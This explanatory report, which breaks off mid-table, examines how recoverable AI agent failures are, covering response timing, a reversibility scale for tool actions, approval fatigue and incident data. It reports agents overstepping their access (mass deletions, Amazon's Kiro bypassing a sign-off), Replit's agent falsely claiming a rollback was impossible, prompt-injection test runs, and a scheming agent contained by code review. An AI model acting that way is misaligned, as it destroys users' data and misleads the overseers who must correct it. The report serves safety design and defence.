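# Which AI Failures Are Recoverable and How to Keep Them That Way

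## What it means to recover from an AI failure

Some AI failures take little work to put right, some take a lot, and some leave people with nothing useful to do. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. But an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools or software, often many steps between human checks, can delete a file, pay an invoice or email a thousand customers before anyone looks at its work. A failure of either kind is recoverable if people can stop it and can repair or compensate for its harm, using the means they have at hand and an acceptable amount of time, money and effort.

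Suppose an AI agent that runs a clinic's appointment book misreads an instruction, cancels 300 appointments and starts emailing test results to the wrong patients. The receptionist sees it happen and switches the agent off at once, which stops the cancellations and the emails. But 300 patients still have no appointment, some of them have already lost a day's wages travelling to the clinic, and a stranger has read somebody else's diagnosis.

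Switching the agent off was containment, which stops further harm whether or not anyone repairs the harm already done. If the clinic kept a copy of last night's appointment book, it can load that copy. This is restoration, which returns what was changed to its earlier state. The lost wages call for compensation, which makes up for a harm that nobody can undo exactly. The diagnosis is harder to remedy because the stranger cannot unread it. Whether a payment makes up for that is a matter of judgement, and the clinic and the patient may well disagree.

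Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that an off switch is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, but point out that it may stop one component while the wider process continues. If the clinic's billing software charges a fee for every cancelled appointment, for example, it will keep charging those 300 patients after the agent is switched off, because the agent's cancellations are already in the software's queue.

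### The recovery condition

Whether restoration is still possible often depends on timing, which four terms describe. Detection lag is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act knows of it. A night guard who sees the alert but has no password does not count. Response time runs from detection until the corrective action takes effect, including the time people spend deciding. Damage speed is how fast harm accumulates while the failure continues. The point of no return is the moment after which the available means can no longer contain or repair the harm.

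Recovery then requires that

**detection lag + time to decide + time to act < time to the point of no return**

with every clock starting when the failure starts.

Suppose an agent corrupts a company's customer records at noon. The company keeps a single backup, which it will overwrite with the corrupted records at 13:00. An employee notices the problem at 12:40. The engineer on call needs 15 minutes to decide whether to restore the backup, because doing so will also erase the morning's genuine orders, and the restore takes another 10 minutes to run. Recovery fails because these steps take 40 + 15 + 10 = 65 minutes and the company has only 60.

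A designer could have changed any of the four numbers. If the others stayed the same, an automatic check on the records would have needed to raise the alarm in under 35 minutes, or a rule agreed in advance would have needed to cut the decision to under 10. Speeding up the restore is the least promising change here, because halving it to 5 minutes gives a total of exactly 60 and leaves no margin. An easier fix is to extend the deadline. If the company keeps each backup for a day, the same slow response finishes with almost 23 hours to spare.

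It also helps to look first for an action that postpones the point of no return, even if that action repairs nothing. Pausing the backup job might take one minute and needs little thought, because it destroys nothing. An engineer who pauses it at 12:41 removes the 13:00 deadline and can spend the afternoon deciding about the restore.

Designers can sometimes avoid a race between response and harm by holding an action back until it has passed a check. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety argument for a coding agent that might be scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers' aims. One objection is that detecting the scheming and taking the agent down take time, during which its code could reach a product. The reply is to review code before it merges into the shared codebase, so that a slow review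 delays the work but does no harm. When scheming is detected only after a merge, the plan is to trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline, remove it from every build and hold it until reviewers have checked it again.

When harm builds up gradually and no single event like an overwrite marks the deadline for recovery, the deadline depends on how fast the damage grows. If an agent pays out wrong refunds at $200 a minute and the company can absorb a loss of $12,000, the point of no return comes after 60 minutes, or after 30 if the rate is $400 a minute.

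Real agents can be much faster than that. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in 9 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an alleged case in which the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Nobody can read an alert, think about it and intervene in 9 seconds. But restoration has a separate deadline, so it may still be possible after the chance of containment is lost. For example, a backup may stay usable for a month after a deletion that took seconds.

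### Where the condition comes from

Engineers who build chemical plants and cars have worked with this inequality for decades. In industrial safety, the right-hand side is called the process safety time. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines it as the period between a failure that could lead to a hazardous event and "the time by which action has to be completed" to prevent that event, as quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*.

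Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, show how a plant designer calculates it. They take the quantity most closely tied to the accident, such as a temperature or a pressure, and divide the distance still to go by the rate of change:

process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

The refund example has the same form, with dollars in place of degrees. They compare this time with how long an operator needs to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Industry guidance recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm.

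Akintoye and Harrow then simulated part of a plant that makes para-xylene, an industrial chemical. In one scenario, a cooling valve closes and a compressor's outlet heats up, with the alarm at 80°C and the design limit at 120°C. A rise of 2°C a minute would have given the operator 20 minutes, but the simulated rise was much faster. The time available fell well short of the recommended minimum, as it did in the other scenarios they report, a pressure surge and a draining column. They concluded that an alarm would not work as a safety layer in any of them. That leaves an automatic trip, and the same reasoning applies to an agent that can empty a database in seconds.

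The counterpart in cars is the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles' electronics, defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that time. The chipmaker Texas Instruments describes the interval as similar to process safety time, a similarity that exists because ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508.

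*Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues, 2020) calculates how long a backup has to take over when a self-driving car loses its steering in a bend. The wheels straighten and the car drifts out of its lane. On a wide curve (radius 380 metres, 100 km/h), the car reaches the lane marking after 0.99 seconds. It needs about half a second to settle once steering returns, which leaves the backup 0.49 seconds to take over. On a tight curve (88 metres, 50 km/h), the car reaches the marking after 0.74 seconds, which leaves the backup 0.24 seconds. No driver can be relied on to take over that quickly. The engineers therefore kept a second controller running the same calculations in parallel with the first, so that it can detect a failure and complete the switch within 10 milliseconds.

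That half second of settling shows why the endpoint must be defined carefully. The point of no return is the last moment at which a remedy can still finish its work, which can come well before any visible accident. The starting point needs the same care. A note from InstMC, the British Institute of Measurement and Control, discusses the rule of thumb that a safety system should respond in less than half the process safety time. It measures that time from when the system trips, because the moment of the original failure may be impossible to determine. By that measure, the company with the corrupted records had 20 minutes left at 12:40. The rule would have allowed it 10 minutes to respond, but it needed 25. A team that measures its response from the alert and its deadline from the failure will overestimate the time it has left.

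The comparison with AI has limits. A plant engineer can derive the rate of change from flow rates and the size of a vessel, but nobody can do the equivalent calculation for an agent with broad access to a company's systems, because the deadline depends on which of many things the agent breaks. Even in cars the calculation is less exact than it looks. Jones and colleagues note that common practice is to record the moment of the fault definitively but to judge the onset of the hazard subjectively. For an AI deployment, the condition gives a firm number only where the deadline is a known setting, such as how long backups last or when a payment becomes final. Elsewhere it can still rule out a plan that cannot work, such as relying on a human approver to stop damage that takes seconds.

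### Severity and reversibility

None of these times measures how bad a failure is. An email that reveals one employee's salary to one colleague does little harm, but the harm is permanent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. That failure was large, but the outage ended. Customers' losses during the outage are a matter for compensation.

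EU law partly separates the two questions. The AI Act's *Article 7* lists what the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the EU's list of high-risk AI systems. The criteria include the potential extent of the harm, including its intensity and the number of people affected, and whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available. The same article then bars the Commission from treating any outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This legal presumption is cautious and probably sensible, since it keeps a company from arguing that an injury is reversible because it heals, but it is too coarse to describe which harms can be reversed, because it groups a wrongly refused benefit that an office corrects the next day with a death.

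Assessing a failure's severity separately from whether it can be repaired matters in practice because the two affect where money should go. Severe but repairable failures justify good backups and a practised response. For permanent failures, even small ones if they are frequent, money spent on repair is wasted and should go to prevention. Any scale for rating single actions or whole failures needs to record both properties, or its users will misdirect their effort.

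### The same error in different settings

Whether a failure is recoverable depends on its setting as well as on the failure itself, and three deletions show how much the setting can matter. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze on all changes. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that the agent told Lemkin a rollback (a return to a saved earlier version) was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back. A year later the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed its database. Backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a report on a Russian security-news site. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a deletion that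 erased months of work.

In each case, an agent with write access deleted something it should have left alone, and the result depended on what somebody had saved beforehand. Lemkin's case also shows how the decision step can go wrong. The agent reported that recovery was impossible when it was possible, and if Lemkin had believed it, the loss would have been permanent.

Unlike these stories, experiments with simulated robots can hold everything else equal. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the full state of a robot and its control software every few steps during each attempt at a task. They then replayed the rest of the attempt many times from the saved states, either letting the robot carry on or first running a short scripted recovery, in which it freezes, lowers and releases what it holds if necessary, and pulls back. They counted a state as recoverable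 if the robot's estimated chance of finishing in the remaining time was at least one half. In one failed attempt, step 48 was the last recoverable state, and by step 56 the chance of finishing was gone.

Across 66 failures of one robot controller, only 14 contained any recoverable state when the robot could do nothing but carry on. When a scripted recovery was also available, 34 of the same 66 did, so the added remedy made 20 more failures recoverable. Under other test conditions the script did worse than carrying on, so an extra remedy doesn't help an operator who uses it at the wrong time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also do not assume that the chances of recovery only fall over time. Whether a failure has passed the point of no return therefore always depends on which remedies are available and what counts as success, and a claim that it "cannot be undone" is incomplete without both.

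The evidence from deployed AI systems is broader and less controlled. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 types of failure. Every type occurred both when a user took part at each step and when the agent worked largely on its own. They conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on how an organisation deploys an agent, not only on the underlying model. Incident reports seldom include details such as which actions needed approval, so the researchers could distinguish only two broad levels of autonomy, and their data cannot show how much deployment and the model each contribute. Still, the finding is consistent with the deletion and robot cases. A safety test of a model on its own cannot establish whether its mistakes will be recoverable, because recovery depends on backups, permissions and people outside the model.

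## Judging whether a single action can be undone

An operator who wants to rate an agent's action in advance therefore has to rate its setting too. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a scale for this, with five classes, R0 to R4, that describe what recovery would take if the action turned out to be a mistake.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
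| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Looking up a row in a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable result | Creating a database table, which a later command can remove except for a small trace | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
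| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Emailing a confidential file to an outsider | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action must meet three requirements to count as R1. The earlier state must exist in full, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand. The agent, or the person it acts for, must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of every change may satisfy the first requirement, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to reverse a change, and it doesn't remove an outsider's knowledge of one.

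If the clinic's agent cancels one appointment, last night's copy of the appointment book meets the first requirement, and an account that can reload the copy meets the second. But if the booking system texts the patient, who then books elsewhere, the third is not met and the cancellation is R2 at best. The published rules are looser. Under them, a change's rating depends on whether the change itself can be restored, even if it triggers an incidental notification, and R4 applies only to content that the agent means to deliver to outsiders. A clinic would be wise to be stricter, since patients act on such texts.

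The worst effect of an action decides its class, and any action the rules do not cover is classed as R4. Saving a copy can lower the class, but only if the system confirms the copy before the agent acts, and no copy can lower the class of a disclosure. The class does not account for malfunctions, in which the tool does something other than what the agent asked. An action stays in R1 only while the backup it relies on is available.

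### How far to trust a rating

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 (5.8%) in R1, 18 (3.4%) in R2, 39 (7.3%) in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. More than half of the tools that can change anything are in R4, the irreversible class, partly because a tool's basic rating reflects the broadest thing it can do.

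Many tools already carry labels from their developers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two, and 118 differed from their ratings. The labels gave a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. An operator who requires approval for R2 and above, and who relied on the labels instead of Waghmare and Sufi's registry of ratings, would skip approval for 20 tools that the registry rates R2 or higher and require it for 41 that the registry rates below R2.

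These disagreements do not show which side is right, and little evidence supports the registry's ratings. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance, and Sufi was its only reviewer, again with AI assistance. Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools in the review. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The disagreement was greatest in R1, where Sufi confirmed the ratings of only one of the 31 tools and raised the other 30. R1 is the highest class in which an agent may act without asking, so an operator should test an R1 rating before relying on it.

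Waghmare and Sufi then worked out where a gate built on the classes would have paused agents in 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public test suites. In 949 of these runs, the testers had planted hostile instructions in material the agent read. The other 1,209 were harmless. The gate required approval for any call classed R2 or higher. Once an agent had read any data, the gate also treated every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list.

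In 47 runs the attack reached its goal, and in 29 of those Waghmare and Sufi could tie the success to a particular action. The gate would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have paused 18. Over the harmless runs, the gate would have made 1,904 approval requests and the simpler rule 1,895, although Waghmare and Sufi had hypothesised that the gate would make fewer. The gate's whole advantage came from treating a web page visit as a possible leak, since the address an agent requests can carry stolen data. When they counted visits as ordinary reading, the gate also caught 18, so its finer grading of actions did not contribute to the improvement. They did not rerun the agents, so the replay cannot show whether a person would have refused any of the 29 actions.

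### When an undo erases someone else's work

The same paper tests whether standard ways of undoing an action work. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

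Git, the program most developers use to keep successive versions of their code, has a command that undoes the latest saved change. It undid the agent's change when nothing else had happened since. When a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, it removed the colleague's change from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. When the agent's change completed a merge, the command also lost some of Git's records.

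The database test is the strongest evidence against judging a recovery only by comparing the state before the action with the state after the undo. An agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, but the colleague's row was gone. A recovery test must therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work has survived. In these experiments, a guard that checked for later changes and refused to continue if it found any preserved the colleague's work each time, but left the repair to a person.

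The same action can belong in different classes on different computers. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved drafts. They could recover a draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and they could not recover one from a rich-text editor in any of the three.

These were all small tests on artificial data, with edits made one at a time. Waghmare and Sufi state that their evidence does not establish that the registry is accurate overall, that recovery is generally reliable, or that the scheme reduces harm in real use. Still, even one failure shows that having an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone.

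### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates what agents actually do, whereas a registry counts what they could do. It uses 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%.

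In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions. At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would take 80 irreversible actions daily. Most would be deliberate, such as sending an email the company meant to send. But if one in a hundred were a mistake, the company would make about four permanent mistakes every five days.

The 0.8% estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the calls were probably simulations with no real consequences, and Anthropic could not tell which. Claude also judged each call separately, so it could miss harm that results only from a series of steps. Long coding jobs with many small file edits make up a large share of the calls. The share of whole tasks with at least one irreversible step must be higher than 0.8%, unless almost every task consists of a single call.

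This figure and the 21.5% of tools in R4 measure different things, so the gap between them is less of a contradiction than it looks. The R4 figure counts each tool once, however rarely it is used, and rates it by its broadest effect. This figure counts a tool every time an agent calls it and rates what the call appeared to do. For example, nearly all calls to a database tool that can destroy records may be harmless queries.

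The type of work agents do probably explains the low share of irreversible actions better than a preference for read-only tools does. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and version control makes most code edits easy to reverse. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public tools and found that those that change something directly made up 36% of the tools but 65% of downloads. Downloads are a poor guide to calls, though, because a developer may install a file editor once and an agent may then use it thousands of times. If the type of work is the reason, the share of irreversible actions should rise as agents take on more work in sales, finance and customer service.

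An operator can use the registry's approach to decide which tools to give an agent, and the usage figure to estimate how much work a gate will create. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a gate on only those calls would interrupt about once in 125 calls. The gate in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, which started at R2, would have interrupted more than one in five calls on harmless runs.

### What to send for approval

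Reversibility alone is a poor rule for deciding what needs approval. A meeting reminder is as irreversible as a leaked contract, and if a company requires approval for every reminder, the approver will soon stop reading the requests. Waghmare and Sufi say their classes do not replace a judgement of severity. A workable rule would let R0 actions and tested R1 actions run without approval, set a spending limit for R2, and require approval for R3 and R4 unless the worst plausible harm is trivial.

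Commercial products already make similar distinctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of safeguards in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk operations. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person approve an action, or take back control and change its details before it runs. Changing the details is useful when the action is right but the amount or the recipient is wrong.

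The coding agent Claude Code has an optional "auto mode" that relies more on reversibility. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent needs no approval to read files or to edit files inside the project, because users can review those edits through version control. A second AI model checks most other actions. Its default rules block actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and sending internal data externally.

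### Approval by habit

An approval step only helps if the reviewer sometimes says no. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may deserve approval, but people also turn the prompts off. In Anthropic's autonomy study, new users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

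The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work, and it advises against rules that require a person to approve every action. This approach is reasonable for edits a developer can reverse, but it does not help with an agent that can wipe a database in nine seconds.

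*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits every command in the script.

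Asking for approval more often can let more dangerous actions through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further request. When the gate sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. The result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact percentages.

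People approve bad requests even in short sessions, so fatigue is not the only problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 excessive requests (40%). Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 excessive requests that reached them (67%). One request was to permanently delete an old work timesheet. In the first group, 12 of 34 people approved it, as did 17 of the 29 who saw it in the second.

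The second group saw fewer prompts, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the difference. Part of it is because people who chose "never" did not see the requests they would have refused. But the second group also blocked less overall, about 40% of the excessive actions compared with 60% in the first group. For actions that nobody can undo, a firm "never" with a deliberate procedure for exceptions is safer than "ask me", which postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be less careful.

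Better approval prompts help to some extent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send an approved recipient a file that it has secretly filled with raw invoice rows. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four prompt designs. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 32.5% with a prompt that included the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. A fourth design used the same facts but stated the combined effect in one place, and the approval rate fell to 24.2%.

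Most of that gain came from giving reviewers the facts. The last step, from 32.5% to 24.2%, is small enough that it could be due to chance. Reviewers also took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt and approved 86% of legitimate requests, down from 92%. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which should have kept reviewers alert, so a reviewer who sees one unsafe request a month may well do worse.

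Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and recommend that permission requests make clear whether an action is reversible. They warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that organisations rotate reviewers between tasks, exclude anyone who benefits from approval, and monitor whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise.

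Having another AI model approve actions avoids approval fatigue but introduces other errors. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted a vague instruction as consent. A user who says "clean up", for example, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic does not offer the mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

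### Actions that never reach the gate

Some dangerous actions go ahead without a request for approval because the gate does not cover them. Claude Code users often set up blanket permissions for convenience, such as one that lets the agent run any Python script, and a script can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends the blanket rules on a known list, though Anthropic concedes that the list will always be incomplete. Sorting tools automatically also leaves gaps. When Yan used a language model to assign tools to categories and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked got through. Treating every unknown tool as R4 closes part of this gap, but it does not catch tools that the model confidently puts in the wrong category.

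An agent can also bypass an approval gate by inheriting the permissions of the person it works for. Press reports give this explanation for the 13-hour outage that Amazon's agent Kiro caused at AWS, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* reports that Kiro had inherited the access of the engineer in charge, which was broader than intended, so the deletion never triggered the required sign-off.

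Amazon disputes much of this coverage. It says the event briefly interrupted one service, the cost-tracking tool Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also denies that a second event, which employees had described to the newspaper, affected AWS.

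The two sides disagree about how much to blame AI, but both attribute the failure to overly broad access. As Amazon says, a person with the same access could have deleted the same environment, but an engineer would have had to choose the deletion and carry it out, and might have hesitated at either point. Once the engineers let Kiro work without intervention, the only remaining check was the sign-off, which depended on whose access the agent was using.

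Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. An operator can go further by giving each agent its own account, with less access than its supervisor has, and by tying the approval requirement to the action. Deleting a live environment interrupts a service even if engineers can rebuild it, so it is at least R3 and should need a second person's approval whichever account the agent is using.

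## Sorting whole failures by reversibility, delay and speed

Rating an agent's actions one at a time misses failures that build up over many actions. Restoring the old values can undo an agent's wrong edit to one customer's file. But if the agent makes the same edit to 40,000 files over three months, and staff refuse claims because of it, restoring the values no longer repairs the harm. Some failures involve no agent action to rate, such as when thieves copy a model or a team forgets how to do work it has handed over to AI.

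Whole failures therefore need their own ratings for whether people can reverse the harm, how long it stays hidden and how fast it grows. Several schemes already sort AI risks, but each leaves out at least one of these properties.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sort cases of loss of control by how bad they are and how hard they are to stop. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. The mildest of the three degrees, a deviation, causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, and the main example is human extinction.

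To arrive at these degrees, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, from existing studies of similar disasters or by a rough calculation. They plotted these 12 on a graph by severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

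Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, where 0 stands for $1 and 100 for $550 trillion. The deviation category ends at $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale, a limit adapted from a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance. Eight scenarios were bounded and four, all of them human extinction, were strict. None was a deviation, because even the least costly came to about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers reserve the term "loss of control" for large disasters, and they class present-day mishaps such as Replit's database deletion as deviations.

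Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes of the graph because the scenarios contained little information about persistence. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show a severe failure that is easy to stop or a small one that nobody can stop. The researchers consider the two measures roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios and invite others to find a better method.

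The financial cost of a smaller failure is a poor guide to whether the damage is permanent. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. This failure ranks by cost as a deviation, the mildest of the three degrees, but the command bypassed the recycle bin and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

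Persistence also measures only whether people can contain a failure. Stix and colleagues compare containment to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. Two of their bounded scenarios are engineered pandemics, and a pandemic that people eventually contain counts as bounded however many it kills. They left out human disempowerment because its course is too uncertain for their method. The degrees are useful for deciding which disasters deserve national planning, but a company can't use them to decide which of its own failures it could repair.

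### Reversibility in company and EU rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses reversibility as one test for which risks the company tracks most closely. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk meets the last test if people would feel the harm as soon as it occurs, or if the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A harm is severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

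Because of the "or", the test excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable, so a sudden harm can qualify even if people could repair it. The test starts when the harm occurs, so it does not measure how long a fault might go unnoticed beforehand.

Three areas met all five tests in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Persuasion did not, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown did not either, because OpenAI judged that threat too poorly understood to track in the same way. The company continued to research it.

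OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements, does not contain the "instantaneous or irremediable" test. It covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and OpenAI judges the remaining risk by scale and probability. It also covers harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the persuasion risks the earlier document excluded.

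OpenAI has not necessarily dropped the test. OpenAI (2026) stated on publication that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to assess a new model. It matters whether the rewrite keeps the test, because a rule based only on scale and probability treats a billion-dollar outage the same as a billion-dollar permanent loss.

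The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closer to a full set of properties. Under its Appendix 1, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, a systemic risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market" and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The appendix also lists characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic. The list includes high velocity, where harm could outpace efforts to limit it, and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, but it doesn't include detection lag.

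The criteria in Article 7 of the AI Act include reversibility, whether a person can override the system, and whether the law offers redress. They don't include how long a harm stays hidden or how fast it grows.

### Why multiplying scores can hide a permanent failure

Engineers have scored whole failures for decades with a method called failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a product or process could fail and scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection, where 10 means existing checks would almost certainly miss it. In the traditional version, the team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

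Suppose the clinic with the appointment agent scores two failures this way:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives out the wrong opening hours | 2 | 9 | 6 | 108 |
| The agent emails a diagnosis to a stranger | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |

If the clinic addresses only failures that score above 100, it will correct the opening hours but not the emailed diagnosis, because low scores for occurrence and detection offset the diagnosis's high severity. Quick detection helps little here, since the stranger has already read the email. The scores are also only rankings, so an 8 isn't necessarily four times as bad as a 2, and multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning.

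Multiplying in a fourth score for reversibility can still leave a permanent failure ranked below a reversible one. If the diagnosis email scored 10 for being permanent and the opening hours scored 1, the products would be 480 and 108, which is the right order. But if the clinic later decided that the email was very rare and very easy to spot, and scored it 1 on both, its product would fall to 80, again below the opening hours.

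In 2019 the car industry's American and German trade associations replaced the product with a lookup table that puts severity first. A team that still uses the product could get much of the benefit by also reviewing every permanent failure, however low its product. It would still need to estimate delay separately, because the detection score measures whether a check will catch a fault, not how many days that will take.

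### What incident records can and cannot count

Reported incidents provide some evidence of how detection and repair go wrong in practice. Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for agent product names, an "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the titles. They removed duplicates and cases that involved no real agent, no actual harm or no failure in people's dealings with the agent, then sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 types of failure.

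Two of the researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents to test whether they would agree, then divided up the rest. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the types of failure and was 0.95 for the level of autonomy. On this measure 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so the coding was fairly consistent. Four of the types concern detection, containment and repair:

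| What went wrong | Incidents | User took part at each step | Agent worked largely on its own |
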